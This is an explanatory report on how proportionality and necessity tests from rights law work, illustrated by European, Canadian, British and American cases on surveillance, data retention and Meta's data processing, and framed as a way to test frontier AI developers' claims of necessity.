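# Necessity and proportionality tests from rights law applied to claims about AI risk

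## How courts test a claim that something is necessary

Courts use proportionality to decide whether a government, or in some settings a company, may interfere with a person's rights. Most rights have limits, so a state may tap a telephone, seize a book or keep a file on a resident, but it has to justify doing so, and the justification nearly always contains the word "necessary". Judges in Germany, Strasbourg, Luxembourg, Ottawa and London have divided that word into separate questions, and a measure can fail at any of them. Courts first check that a law permits the measure, then apply the proportionality test, which consists of legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balancing, in that order.

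Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also make claims of necessity. They argue that a model good at programming will unavoidably be good at breaking into software, that models have to keep growing, or that nobody can build a useful model without other people's data. A judge hearing such a claim would ask what the practice is for, whether it achieves that purpose, and what other means would achieve it.

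### The steps, worked through one example

Suppose thieves take 100 items a year from the changing room of a town-run swimming pool, and the manager wants to put a camera there. A swimmer objects that the camera would violate her privacy.

The court first asks whether a rule permits the filming and is clear enough for swimmers to know when the manager may film and what happens to the recordings. If national law forbids cameras where people undress, the case ends here. This step is meant to prevent arbitrary power, as Murray (2020) explains in *Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI*, which uses police facial recognition as its example.

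Next the manager has to name a legitimate aim, meaning a lawful and defined purpose. "Security" is too vague. Murray makes the same complaint about police forces that give "preventing crime and protecting public order" as their reason for scanning faces. That phrase describes all policing, so nobody can learn from it what the officers will actually do. An outsider can check a narrower aim, such as finding people with outstanding arrest warrants as they pass through one part of a city. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, expects similar precision from companies. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) treats an interest as legitimate only if it is lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and "real and present" rather than speculative. The pool manager can meet that standard because the aim is to reduce theft from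 the changing room, and the thefts are on record.

Suitability requires that the measure can advance its aim. This is usually the easiest step to pass, but some measures fail it. The manager's camera would fail if nobody looked at the recordings, or if it ran only on weekdays and the thieves came at weekends. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU version of this step as requiring a minimum level of effectiveness and that the authority pursue its aim consistently and systematically.

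At the necessity step, the court looks for a means that would achieve the aim with less harm and judges the measure against that alternative, called the comparator. Here the swimmer might propose better locks, an attendant, and a camera in the corridor outside, where everyone is dressed. The manager will probably answer that an attendant costs more than a camera. Whether that answer counts is disputed. Murray would let a state plead savings where a new technology continues what officials could already do, such as matching a traveller's face to a passport. He would not allow this where the technology is a step-change, such as following people across a whole city's cameras, because the state is then acquiring a new power and the costs cannot be compared like for like. On that view the manager's savings carry little weight, because a camera in the changing room would keep a permanent visual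 record of people undressing, which an attendant never did.

The last step is balancing. Even if nothing else works, the court has to decide whether the gain justifies the remaining harm to rights. It may well conclude that protecting a few dozen phones and watches does not justify filming every swimmer, including children, in the changing room.

Necessity and balancing are easily confused, but they require different evidence. Necessity compares one means with another, so most of the argument is about facts, such as how many thefts each arrangement prevents and how intrusive it is. Balancing weighs a gain against a different kind of harm, which can't be settled by counting thefts. A party that argues only that its aim is important has not addressed necessity, because the camera may be unnecessary even if theft is a serious problem.

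### Where the test comes from, and how the wording varies

The method grew out of German public law. Prussian administrative courts used an early form of it in the late nineteenth century to keep the police within their powers, and after 1949 the Federal Constitutional Court turned it into a general check on legislation. In 1958 the court reviewed a Bavarian rule that let officials refuse to license a new pharmacy if the area already had enough of them. Bavaria argued that the rule protected public health. The judges accepted that aim but rejected the rule, because the state could protect patients by regulating how pharmacists make and sell medicines, without barring qualified people from the trade.

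The European Convention on Human Rights permits interference with several rights where it is "necessary in a democratic society". The leading case on what this means is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), which concerned a publisher whose handbook for schoolchildren the British authorities had seized as obscene. The court held that "necessary" does not mean "indispensable", but is less flexible than words such as "useful", "reasonable" or "desirable". Judge Hermann Mosler explained in a separate opinion (available on Lexploria) that "indispensable" would be too narrow and would not match how domestic law uses the word "necessary". Under the *Handyside* judgment, the interference must answer a "pressing social need" and be proportionate to its aim, and the authorities must give "relevant and sufficient" reasons for it. Later Strasbourg judgments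 repeated these phrases, which Murray collects.

Because "necessary" falls between "useful" and "indispensable", someone who says that a practice "cannot be avoided" must show more than that it is useful. An opponent does not disprove necessity merely by showing that the world would go on without the practice.

Canada's Supreme Court set out the steps with unusual clarity in *R v Oakes* (1986). Police had caught David Oakes with a small quantity of hashish oil, and the drugs statute required anyone found in possession to prove that he did not intend to sell. The court held that a limit on a Charter right must have a "pressing and substantial" objective, be rationally connected to that objective, impair the right as little as possible, and have effects in proportion to the objective. The statute failed the rational connection test, which this report calls suitability, because possession of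 a small amount is poor evidence of an intention to sell.

The British restatement comes from *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). The Treasury had cut an Iranian bank off from the London financial market because of suspected links to the financing of Iran's nuclear programme. Lord Reed asked whether the authority could have used a less intrusive measure "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective", and British courts have used this form of the necessity question ever since. He dissented on the result. Nobody doubted the importance of stopping nuclear proliferation, but the majority ruled against the Treasury, largely because it had not explained why it singled out this bank when other Iranian banks posed the same problem.

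In EU law the test is set out in Article 52(1) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights. A limitation on a right must have a basis in law, respect the "essence" of the right, and be "necessary and genuinely meet objectives of general interest" or protect the rights of others. The Canadian and British lists have no essence requirement. Under it, a measure that destroys the core of a right fails however much good it would do, though judges seldom find that this has happened. *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (2025) quotes the article in its account of a dispute over stored phone records. In that case the Court of Justice called the interference "particularly serious", held that it left the essence intact, and struck the law down as disproportionate.

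All these texts primarily concern public authorities. Companies encounter the same terms mainly in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets them process personal data without consent for a legitimate interest, provided that the processing is necessary for that interest and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. In *Personal Data Processing for Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015) applies the Strasbourg scale when he considers whether an advertiser's tracking is "necessary".

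### Who has to prove it, and how far judges defer

In rights cases, the burden of proof generally rests on the party that interferes with the right, so that party loses if it cannot prove its claim. *Oakes* puts the burden on whoever defends the limit, to the ordinary civil standard of a balance of probabilities. The EU version comes from Miguel Poiares Maduro, an Advocate General at the Court of Justice, who advises the judges in a public, non-binding opinion before they decide. He wrote that an authority that interferes with a right "must demonstrate that the measure is the least restrictive" for its aim. The case-law site Swarb quotes the passage in its digest of *Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland*.

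Nobody can disprove every alternative that someone might imagine, so in practice the dispute narrows to the alternatives that the opponent names or that other people already use. The authority has to explain why those would not be enough. A record of what it considered beforehand helps a great deal. Murray recommends that states work through purpose and alternatives before they deploy an AI system and keep the record, partly so that they can give convincing reasons later.

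The more judges defer to an authority, accepting its assessment without repeating the work, the less strictly they test its claim of necessity. In *Handyside*, the Strasbourg court gave national authorities a wide "margin of appreciation" on public morals because it thought they could assess their society's needs better than an international judge could, and the publisher lost. In EU law, courts usually defer because the subject is technically complex. Mougan and colleagues note that regulators have some discretion where a question calls for a complex, evidence-based assessment that a court could not do better in hindsight.

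Courts defer less as the interference with a right becomes more serious. For serious interferences such as mass surveillance, European courts apply strict necessity, a demanding version of the test in which general assurances about usefulness carry little weight. A ministry defending a modest interference on a technical subject may need little more than a coherent explanation, while a security service that wants everyone's phone records needs evidence. The usual grounds for deference are expertise and an electoral mandate. A private company can claim expertise, as a regulator can, but it has no electoral mandate.

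### Equally effective, or merely adequate?

Lawyers disagree about how good an alternative has to be before it counts, and many necessity claims turn on the answer.

*Huber* shows the dispute most clearly. Heinz Huber, an Austrian, moved to Germany in 1996 to work as an insurance agent. Germany kept data about him in a central register of foreign nationals, including his entries and exits, his passports and his residence status. It had no such register for Germans, who were listed only in their district's population register, one of about 7,700. Huber asked the authorities to delete his file, and they refused. The German appeal court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether administrative simplification could make such a register necessary.

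In his opinion of April 2008, Maduro reasoned that if the district registers performed adequately, the central register was not necessary, even if it was more effective, convenient or user-friendly.

The European Court of Justice took a different approach in *Heinz Huber v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2008). It held that a central register could be necessary even if the district registers already held all the relevant data, so long as centralisation made the application of the residence rules more effective. But the register could hold only the data that officials needed for those rules, only authorities with powers in that field could have access, and the German court had to check the facts. Germany's other purpose was statistics. The court held that storing data on named individuals for that purpose could not be necessary "on any basis", because anonymous figures would serve just as well.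 The two approaches agree about the statistics, where the milder means is equally effective, but they differ when the milder means is slightly less effective.

Later EU judgments mostly follow the judges. Milos Novovic, a law professor in Oslo, lists seven of them in *Response to EDPB Recommendations 2/2025*, a critique of regulators who wanted to stop online shops from making customers open accounts. The court repeatedly asks whether the interest "cannot reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means" that restrict rights less. A railway company, for example, did not need to know whether a customer was "Mr" or "Ms", because a name alone personalises a message equally well. The owners of an apartment block could defend cameras in its shared areas on the ground that their earlier security measures had "proved to be insufficient". The wording varies, however. In *Schecke*, a 2010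 case about publishing the names of people who received farm subsidies, the court looked for milder measures that would "still contribute effectively" to the aim, which is a looser phrase as Novovic presents it. Advocates General differ too. In the later litigation over phone records, Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe read strict necessity to mean that no other measure could be "as effective" while interfering less, as reported in Capacity Media's *EU's top lawyer backs telcos in dispute about personal data retention*.

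Suppose that the changing-room camera would prevent 80 of the pool's 100 thefts a year, and that the swimmer's plan, with locks, an attendant and a camera in the corridor, would prevent 72. The plan is 90% as effective and films nobody undressed. Let *M* be the effect of the measure, *C* the effect of the comparator, and *A* the level of protection that the court considers good enough. On the "equally effective" reading, the comparator counts only if *C* ≥ *M*, so the swimmer's plan does not count. On the "adequate" reading, it counts if *C* ≥ *A*, so the plan counts whenever *A* is 72 or less. If the court thought that the pool had to prevent at least 75 thefts, the camera would pass the test on either reading.

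| Reading | What the court asks about the swimmer's plan | Result at the necessity step |
|---|---|---|
| Equally effective (the formula listed by Novovic) | Does it prevent at least 80 thefts? | No. The camera is necessary and the case moves on to balancing. |
| No unacceptable compromise (Lord Reed in *Bank Mellat*) | Would eight more thefts a year unacceptably compromise the aim? | Probably not, so the camera probably fails. |
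| Adequate (Maduro in *Huber*) | Does preventing 72 thefts in 100 control the problem well enough? | If so, the camera fails and the court never reaches balancing. |

Novovic has a good argument for the stricter demand on alternatives. If any conceivable milder method could defeat a claim of necessity, hardly any modern practice would count as necessary. Card payments would fail because cash on delivery exists, and customer databases would fail because paper files exist. He adds that a rival firm's ability to manage without a fraud check doesn't show that its own methods catch fraud equally well. Another argument is constitutional. A court that declares 72 prevented thefts to be enough is choosing the level of protection, and that choice normally belongs to those accountable to voters.

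A test that rejects only those measures with an equally effective alternative favours the most intrusive measure, because that measure will often achieve slightly more than the next one down. The party that interferes with a right can also define its aim so that no alternative fits. Zuiderveen Borgesius's thesis, *Improving Privacy Protection in the Area of Behavioural Targeting* (2015), gives the example of an advertising network that follows people across thousands of websites. The network could let firms advertise without tracking anyone, by showing car advertisements on websites about cars, but no alternative will be as good if its aim is to run a business that specialises in tracking. In *Alberta v Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), a case about photographs on the driving licences of a religious community, the majority of Canada's Supreme Court said that an alternative need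 not meet the government's objective to exactly the same degree, because an over-precise objective would put the law beyond scrutiny. It still upheld the photo requirement, because the proposed alternative would have significantly compromised the objective.

The gap between the readings is somewhat narrower in practice than it appears in the table. The EU formula contains the word "reasonably", and Mougan and colleagues, who require equal effectiveness, would treat two methods as equal if the difference between them is negligible. They concede that deciding what is negligible takes a normative judgement when the evidence is incomplete. An alternative that narrowly fails at the necessity step still matters at the balancing step, where the court can credit the camera only with the eight thefts that it alone would prevent, not with all 80. Eight thefts are very little to weigh against filming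 everyone undressed. The choice of reading therefore matters most where balancing is weak, either because judges defer at that step or because nobody can agree on how to weigh the two sides.

This comparison also depends on somebody knowing the figures. Suppose the pool tries each arrangement for a year and counts 20 thefts with the changing-room camera and 28 with the swimmer's plan. If thefts occur independently, chance alone would typically move the gap between two such counts by about seven, so a difference of eight is weak evidence that the camera prevents more thefts. The manager has not shown that the milder plan is worse, and the swimmer has not shown that it is just as good, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. The burden matters less as the trial gets longer, which is one reason why a party that could easily have tested an alternative but chose not to is in a poor position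 to call its own method necessary.

### Three claims in the form a court could test

Frontier developers rarely put their claims in this form, but the claims can be restated that way. In the first claim, a dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make weapons.

- On dangerous capabilities, the claim is that a developer who wants a model that is excellent at programming and science (the aim) has to train it in ways that also produce dangerous capabilities (the means), because a model with those abilities removed, weakened or kept from most users (the alternative) would be too much worse at the useful work.
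- On scale, the claim is that a developer who wants the benefits of advanced AI, and wants careful companies to be the ones that build it (the aim), has to train ever larger models at the pace of its rivals (the means), because smaller models, narrower ones or a slower schedule (the alternative) would forgo the benefits or hand the lead to someone less careful.
- On data, the claim is that a developer who wants a model with a broad command of language and fact (the aim) has to train it on other people's words and personal data without asking each of them (the means), because licensed, volunteered, anonymised or artificially generated data (the alternative) would not produce a comparable model.

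## Bulk collection of phone and internet records

European governments have argued for two decades that police cannot investigate serious crime properly unless phone and internet companies keep records on all their customers, most of whom are not suspects. Judges have tested that claim of necessity since 2014. Reviewers in the United States and Britain have also used secret files, which courts seldom see, to check similar claims by intelligence agencies.

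### What companies kept, and why on everyone

The EU adopted the Data Retention Directive in 2006, after the bombings in Madrid and London. It required companies to store metadata, which is information about a communication other than its content. For mobile calls, they recorded who called whom, when, for how long, and which mast the phone was using. For internet access, they recorded when the customer went online and under which IP address, the number that identifies a connection. Companies had to store these records for practically everyone in Europe. Each state chose a storage period between six months and two years.

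Supporters of general retention point out that detectives need records from before they had a suspect. Suppose a woman disappears on 1 March and police first suspect a man on 10 June. They want to know whom he rang in March and whether his phone was near her home. Nobody suspected him then, so an order to retain suspects' records would not have covered his. Police can order his phone company to preserve whatever it still holds, a procedure called "quick freeze", but a company that deletes its records after a month would have nothing left from March. A rule that covered only high-crime districts would help only if she lived in one.

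Governments still rely on this argument. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the 15 member states that answered a 2025 survey considered targeted retention insufficient, and that Estonia has called it technically impractical.

### The rulings of 2014 and 2016

An Irish rights group and more than 11,000 Austrians challenged the directive, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) annulled it in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). The judges accepted the aim of fighting serious crime. They also accepted that the directive was suitable for that aim, because phone records are valuable to investigators. Criminals could avoid the system by using anonymous services, but the court thought this made the measure less effective rather than unsuitable.

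The directive failed at the necessity step. The court held that the importance of the aim could not by itself make such a measure necessary. The directive covered people without even a remote link to serious crime, and it did not limit storage to a period, place or group connected with a threat. It made no exception for lawyers and others with a duty of secrecy. It also let officials see the records without approval from a court or independent body, and gave no criteria for setting the storage period within the range of six months to two years.

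The CJEU distinguishes useful measures from necessary ones. If phone records helped to convict a murderer, storing them was useful. To show that storing everyone's records was necessary, a government has to show that the conviction would have failed under a narrower rule. It would not have failed if the company kept those records anyway for billing, or if a narrower rule would have covered that phone. Governments often cite figures that bear only on usefulness. The European Commission (2025), in its roadmap on police access to data, puts the share of criminal investigations that rely on electronic evidence at 85%. That figure covers all electronic evidence and doesn't measure how many investigations would fail without general retention.

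After the 2014 judgment, governments could still hope that mass storage was acceptable if the law controlled access tightly enough. Sweden and the United Kingdom kept national retention laws, and challenges to both reached the CJEU in *Joined Cases C-203/15 and C-698/15* (2016), known as *Tele2/Watson*. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe advised that general retention could be lawful with strict safeguards, but the court ruled that EU law forbids the "general and indiscriminate" retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime.

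They also allowed a less intrusive measure. A state could order targeted retention against serious crime if it limited the categories of data, the means of communication, the people concerned and the storage period to what was strictly necessary. It had to choose the people on objective evidence of at least an indirect link with serious crime, and it could do so by selecting areas where the risk of such crime was high. Access to the data would normally need prior approval from a court or an independent body.

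The court never found that targeted retention would solve as many crimes as bulk retention, and in some cases it plainly would not. The court was therefore not applying the "equally effective" reading of necessity. In a 2022 judgment about phone evidence in an Irish murder case, it reasoned that effective prosecution depends on all the means available to investigators, not on any single one. This reasoning is close to Maduro's "adequate" reading in *Huber*.

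Governments object that the judges are setting the level of public safety and that they don't understand police work. The second objection is weak. *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026) cites a French Senate report which noted that about 20 member states had explained their operational needs to the court in its main retention cases. The judges heard the argument and rejected it. The objection that judges are setting the level of public safety is stronger, because the court accepted an alternative that would leave some crimes unsolved.

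### How later rulings widened what states may do

Courts in Britain, France and Belgium referred the question to the CJEU again, partly because they feared that its case law would deprive states of a tool they needed for national security. In the first *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, the CJEU (2020) kept the ban on general retention for ordinary policing but created exceptions. A state may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited period if it faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable, and if a court or independent body can review the order. To fight serious crime, it may require them to keep everyone's IP addresses for a limited period. To fight any crime, it may require them to keep account holders' names and contact details. The judgment again approved targeted retention, and also allowed "quick freeze" orders,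 which require companies to preserve data they already hold.

The judges treated IP addresses differently because an address may be the only lead in a crime committed entirely online, such as sharing child abuse images. Police investigating a burglary may have other leads, such as witnesses, fingerprints or stolen goods.

The full court went further in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024), case C-470/21. It concerned Hadopi, a French authority that sent warnings to people who shared films and music illegally. Copyright holders collected the IP addresses they saw on file-sharing networks, and Hadopi asked internet providers which customers were behind them. In 2020 the court had regarded general retention of IP addresses as a serious interference because they can be used to track a person from website to website, as EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* recounts. In 2024 it held that the interference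 need not be serious if providers keep IP addresses, customers' identities and other records in "genuinely watertight" separation. States may then order general retention of IP addresses to fight any crime, including copyright infringement.

| Ruling | Everyone's traffic and location data | Everyone's IP addresses |
|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | Annulled the EU-wide duty to keep them | Annulled with the rest |
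| *Tele2/Watson* (2016) | Not to fight crime; targeted retention allowed against serious crime | No separate rule |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | Only against a serious threat to national security, for a limited period | Allowed against serious crime, for a limited period |
| C-470/21 (2024) | No change | Allowed against any crime, if providers separate the data |

Watertight separation is milder in a different way from targeting, because the company still holds everyone's records, whereas targeting means it never holds most people's. The protection lasts only as long as the company keeps the stores apart and the state doesn't change the rules. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) called the ruling a major U-turn and a reward for governments that had spent a decade ignoring earlier judgments. Mildebrath and González Vidal also report a narrower criticism by the legal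 scholars M. Maurer and E. Tuchtfeld, who think the court gave too little attention to less intrusive alternatives.

The next extension may come from Belgium, whose 2022 law is before the court as case C-661/24. The judges have yet to rule, but Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on 3 September 2026, which the CJEU announced in *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). He would find the Belgian rules unlawful because they let providers decide which data to keep and for how long, and do not require real separation between categories of data. But he would let states order general retention of all traffic and location data, to fight crime as well as to protect national security, if providers kept the categories apart throughout and stored the data only as far as strictly necessary.

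In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026), who campaign against retention, want the court to reject Szpunar's advice. They say Szpunar worries that the present rules force companies to hold several overlapping stores of data, one for each permitted purpose, which raises costs and the risk of a breach. They reply that the court's own exceptions created the problem. They add that Belgium's scheme is targeted only in name, since its criteria cover almost the whole country, and that France and Denmark have in practice made the national-security exception permanent. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the finding that French authorities have affirmed a continuous threat since 1994.

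If that is right, hardly anyone has tried the narrow retention that the court named as an alternative in 2016. Governments may be correct that it would fail, but the Belgian scheme is not evidence of that, because it covers nearly the whole country.

Lawmakers are preparing new rules. The Commission planned to finish an impact assessment in early 2026 and perhaps propose a law by mid-year, but by July it had not published the assessment, and at least one influential member state had reservations. The German government has proposed that internet providers keep IP addresses for three months, with a quick-freeze procedure for certain traffic and location data. Experts disagreed sharply about the plan at a parliamentary hearing in October, the Bundestag reported in *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026).

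### Strasbourg accepts bulk interception

The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, where its Grand Chamber held in May 2021 that a state may operate a bulk interception system. The case followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which tapped international cables and searched the traffic for items of interest. The court reached this conclusion even though bulk interception captures content as well as metadata, and in that respect is more intrusive than the EU directive was.

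As the barrister Milford (2021) explains, the court gave states a wide margin of appreciation in deciding what type of interception they need, and a narrower one on safeguards. It required "end-to-end safeguards", from the authorisation of the interception to the use of the results, because the intrusion grows as analysts move from filtering a mass of traffic to reading one person's messages. Britain lost because no independent body authorised the warrants, the applications did not state the categories of search terms, and officers could use search terms tied to an identifiable person without prior internal approval.

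Under this approach, a challenger can win on procedure but will rarely win on whether the state needed everyone's data. On that question, the judges relied partly on David Anderson's review of Britain's bulk powers, which had concluded that no alternative could replace bulk interception. A lot therefore depends on how good the outside checks were.

### What evidence governments could produce

Europe has few figures on how useful retained data is to police. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that in a 2020 study for the Commission, police forces could not give reliable statistics on how often such data had been decisive. Courts have not insisted on such figures. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the Strasbourg court had "no doubt" that tracing communications could be of considerable importance for law enforcement, though it acknowledged that no empirical data showed this. It still found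 that Slovenia's general retention violated the right to private life.

The best figures, from the Commission's 2011 evaluation of the directive, show that about 70% of the records police asked for were three months old or less, and about 90% were six months old or less. If a country's phone companies kept call records for three months anyway, about 70 of every 100 requests would succeed without any retention law. Requiring companies to keep records for six months would let about 20 more succeed, and extending that to two years would add at most another ten. Three-quarters of the records in a two-year store would be older than six months, so most of the intrusion would serve a tenth of the requests. This calculation probably understates the value of old records, because police can't request what companies have already deleted, and because fraud and child abuse often come to light late.

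A 2026 academic study described in the same briefing compared 11 member states between 2000 and 2019. Crime fell at least a year after states introduced retention, apparently because people felt watched, not because police caught more offenders. If so, the benefit comes from the feeling of constant surveillance, which the CJEU counted as a harm in 2014. Targeted retention would lose some of that deterrence, which supports the governments' argument that bulk retention is necessary, but relying on a recognised harm weakens their argument at the balancing step. This is one study of overall crime rates, and states may have changed other policies when they introduced retention.

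### The American check: plots and phone records

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most telephone calls in the United States under Section 215 of the Patriot Act and kept them for five years. An analyst started with a "seed", a number with a suspected link to terrorism, and looked up its contacts, then their contacts, then the contacts of those. If each number has 75 new contacts, the third step reaches 75³, or about 420,000 numbers. After Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, officials defended it by citing 54 terrorism cases in which NSA surveillance had helped.

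The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency with access to classified material, examined that defence. Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the phone records programme. The board read the files, questioned the agencies, and asked what the records had given investigators that they did not already have and could not have obtained another way. In January 2014 it concluded that it had "not identified a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States (reproduced in beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*).

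In one case, the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who sent about $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought that the FBI might have found him anyway. In other cases, the records supplied extra leads on known suspects, mostly duplicating what the FBI had obtained with its own requests to phone companies, or reassured officials that a foreign plot did not extend to the United States. The board did not think these benefits justified keeping everyone's call records, and recommended by three votes to two that the programme end.

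Two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, wrote dissents, which FreeGovInfo lists with the report. Brand argued that a preventive programme may be worth having even if it has not yet stopped an attack. This is a fair objection to judging any precaution by its past successes, but her argument does not show that a narrower programme would miss the next plot.

Congress tried a narrower programme in 2015. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA requested those connected to specific approved numbers. The NSA shut the programme down in 2019. The PCLOB later found that it had cost about $100 million in four years and had only twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

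### The British check: would anything else have worked?

In 2016 the British opposition made an independent review a condition of its support for a surveillance bill, and the government asked David Anderson, a barrister who reviewed terrorism legislation, to conduct it. *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (Anderson, 2016) covers four powers: bulk interception, bulk acquisition of communications records, bulk hacking of devices (officially "equipment interference"), and bulk personal datasets such as travel records. All four let agencies collect data mostly about people who are not targets.

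Anderson chose three colleagues who already had security clearance. They reviewed about 60 secret case studies from the agencies, checked them against internal documents and intelligence reports, and questioned about 85 officials. For each power, they asked whether other methods, such as targeted interception, informants or individual requests to phone companies, could have produced the same result.

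Anderson's review found a proven operational case for three powers. Alternatives sometimes existed, but were often slower, costlier, more dangerous or more intrusive. Without a bulk database, for example, an officer reconstructing a network of contacts has to request one phone's records, pick out the numbers of interest, send new requests to several companies, and repeat. This may take too long if an attack is close. The case for bulk hacking was "distinct" but not yet proven, because the agencies had no record of using it. Anderson also recommended a technical panel to keep looking for ways to reduce the intrusion, since a power may stop being necessary when technology changes.

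Anderson's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) did not decide whether the powers were proportionate. In a note on the review, he stressed that he had looked only at the operational case, including whether alternatives could have been as effective. The campaign group Liberty (2021) complained that he had therefore not tested necessity at all. That complaint goes too far, because comparing alternatives is most of the necessity step. But he did leave out balancing, so a government cannot cite the review as settling whether the powers are justified.

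### Why the two checks reached different results

The reviewers examined different programmes. In the American case, a good alternative was already in use, since the FBI was asking domestic phone companies for suspects' records. But much of the traffic GCHQ intercepts belongs to people abroad, whose phone companies need not obey a British order. Later in 2014, the American board judged another NSA programme valuable, one that collected the communications of selected foreigners, so it was not hostile to surveillance in general.

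That does not explain the results for bulk acquisition, the British power closest to the American programme. Anderson discussed the PCLOB's finding and noted that the NSA had searched from about 300 seed numbers in a year, while MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications in 2015. British officers therefore relied on their database far more, but the figures do not establish what they would have achieved without it.

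The two reviews also applied different standards, so they could have disagreed even on identical facts. The PCLOB asked whether the records had changed the outcome of an investigation. Anderson considered speed, cost and danger to officers, so he could reject an alternative that reached the same outcome more slowly. His standard was close to the "equally effective" reading, while the PCLOB majority came closer to asking whether ordinary methods were adequate.

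Liberty also objected to who did the checking. Security clearance can take six months, longer than the whole review, so Anderson had to choose from people who already had it, most of whom had past or present ties to the state. According to Professional Security, his technical adviser had been a director at GCHQ and his investigatory adviser had been head of intelligence at the National Crime Agency. Such people know which alternatives are realistic, but they may also share the agencies' assumptions. Independent reviewers inside AI companies face the same problem.

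Both reviews relied largely on examples that the agencies had put forward, and an agency will naturally offer its best cases. In the United States, even those failed to show that the programme made a difference, so weaker cases are unlikely to do better. The British examples showed that sometimes nothing else would have worked as well, but not how often. A court needs to know how often before it can weigh the gain against the privacy of everyone in the database.

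## Meta's claims that it needs its users' data

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has twice argued in European courts that it may use people's personal data without asking them first because it needs the data. The CJEU rejected this claim for personalised advertising in 2023. A court in Cologne accepted it for training AI models in May 2025. In both cases Meta relied on the GDPR's "legitimate interest" ground.

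### A necessity test for private companies

The GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data only on one of six grounds. One is consent. Under the other five, the processing must be necessary for a contract with the person, a legal duty, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, or a legitimate interest. The regulation binds companies as well as public bodies, so a consumer group can challenge Meta's claim of necessity much as a rights group challenges a government's.

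Legitimate interest is the most flexible ground, because the company picks the purpose itself. The CJEU's *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the judgment on the advertising claim, sets out three conditions:

- The company or a third party must pursue a legitimate interest, and the company must have told people what it is.
- The processing must be necessary for that interest. Judges apply the CJEU's usual "just as effectively" formula to milder alternatives, together with data minimisation, the rule that a company may use only the personal data that its purpose requires.
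- The rights and interests of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. Judges ask what those people could reasonably expect, and they pay particular attention to children.

These conditions correspond to legitimate aim, necessity and balancing, and courts examine suitability as part of necessity. The company bears the burden of proof. The CJEU interprets every legal ground for processing data except consent narrowly.

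### Advertising on Facebook

Meta personalised advertising on Facebook using data about what people did on Facebook, on its other services, and on outside websites and apps. It collected the outside data through cookies and embedded features such as the "Like" button, and linked all the data to the person's Facebook account. A visit to a health website could therefore become part of the profile Meta used to choose that person's advertisements.

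In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Federal Cartel Office, decided that Facebook's users had not validly consented to this. Meta went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether the company could rely on another ground.

One possible legal ground for the processing was the contract between Facebook and its users. The CJEU held that processing on this ground must be "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to the contract. The company must show that it could not deliver the main subject of the contract without the processing, and that no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. It is not enough for the processing to be useful. This test is stricter than the *Handyside* standard, under which a measure can be "necessary" without being "indispensable".

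Meta pointed to two features of its service. The first was personalised content. The judges agreed that it was useful to users but thought Facebook could offer an equivalent network without it. The second was "seamless" use of Meta's services together. But people can open a Facebook account without signing up for the others, and each service has its own user agreement, so Facebook did not appear to need data from the other services.

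The judges left the final decision on these points to the German court. In *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case*, Barczentewicz notes that this part of the judgment discusses personalised content but does not directly mention personalised advertising. He adds that later in the judgment, the judges doubted whether the contract required the processing as a whole, which included the advertising.

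Some practitioners think the standard is too high. The National Law Review's *What kinds of processing are necessary* asks what would be indispensable to a social network if personalisation is not. It adds that businesses do not usually choose at random what to offer, which is true but shows only that a feature is valuable to the business. The objection also depends on how one describes the contract. If users sign up for "a personalised network", personalisation is indispensable by definition. The CJEU avoided this problem by asking what people need to use a social network.

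Meta also claimed a legitimate interest in processing the data, since advertising pays for Facebook. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the judges held that this interest could not justify the processing without consent. The claim failed at the balancing step because users could not reasonably expect Meta to process their data for personalised advertising without their consent, even though Facebook is free. The processing was also very extensive and could leave people feeling constantly watched.

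The judges resolved the matter by balancing, so they did not have to decide whether advertising without tracking would earn as much. Meta had good reason to argue that it would earn less. If so, tracking might have passed a necessity test limited to equally effective alternatives, but it would still have failed at the next step, balancing.

### A tennis association and its sponsors

The 2023 judgment did not settle whether making money is a legitimate interest. The Dutch privacy regulator thought it was not. In 2018 the Dutch lawn tennis association, the KNLTB, sold members' data to two sponsors, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. One sponsor sold sports equipment and the other offered lotteries and casino games. The regulator fined the association €525,000, the privacy blog datenschutz notizen reports.

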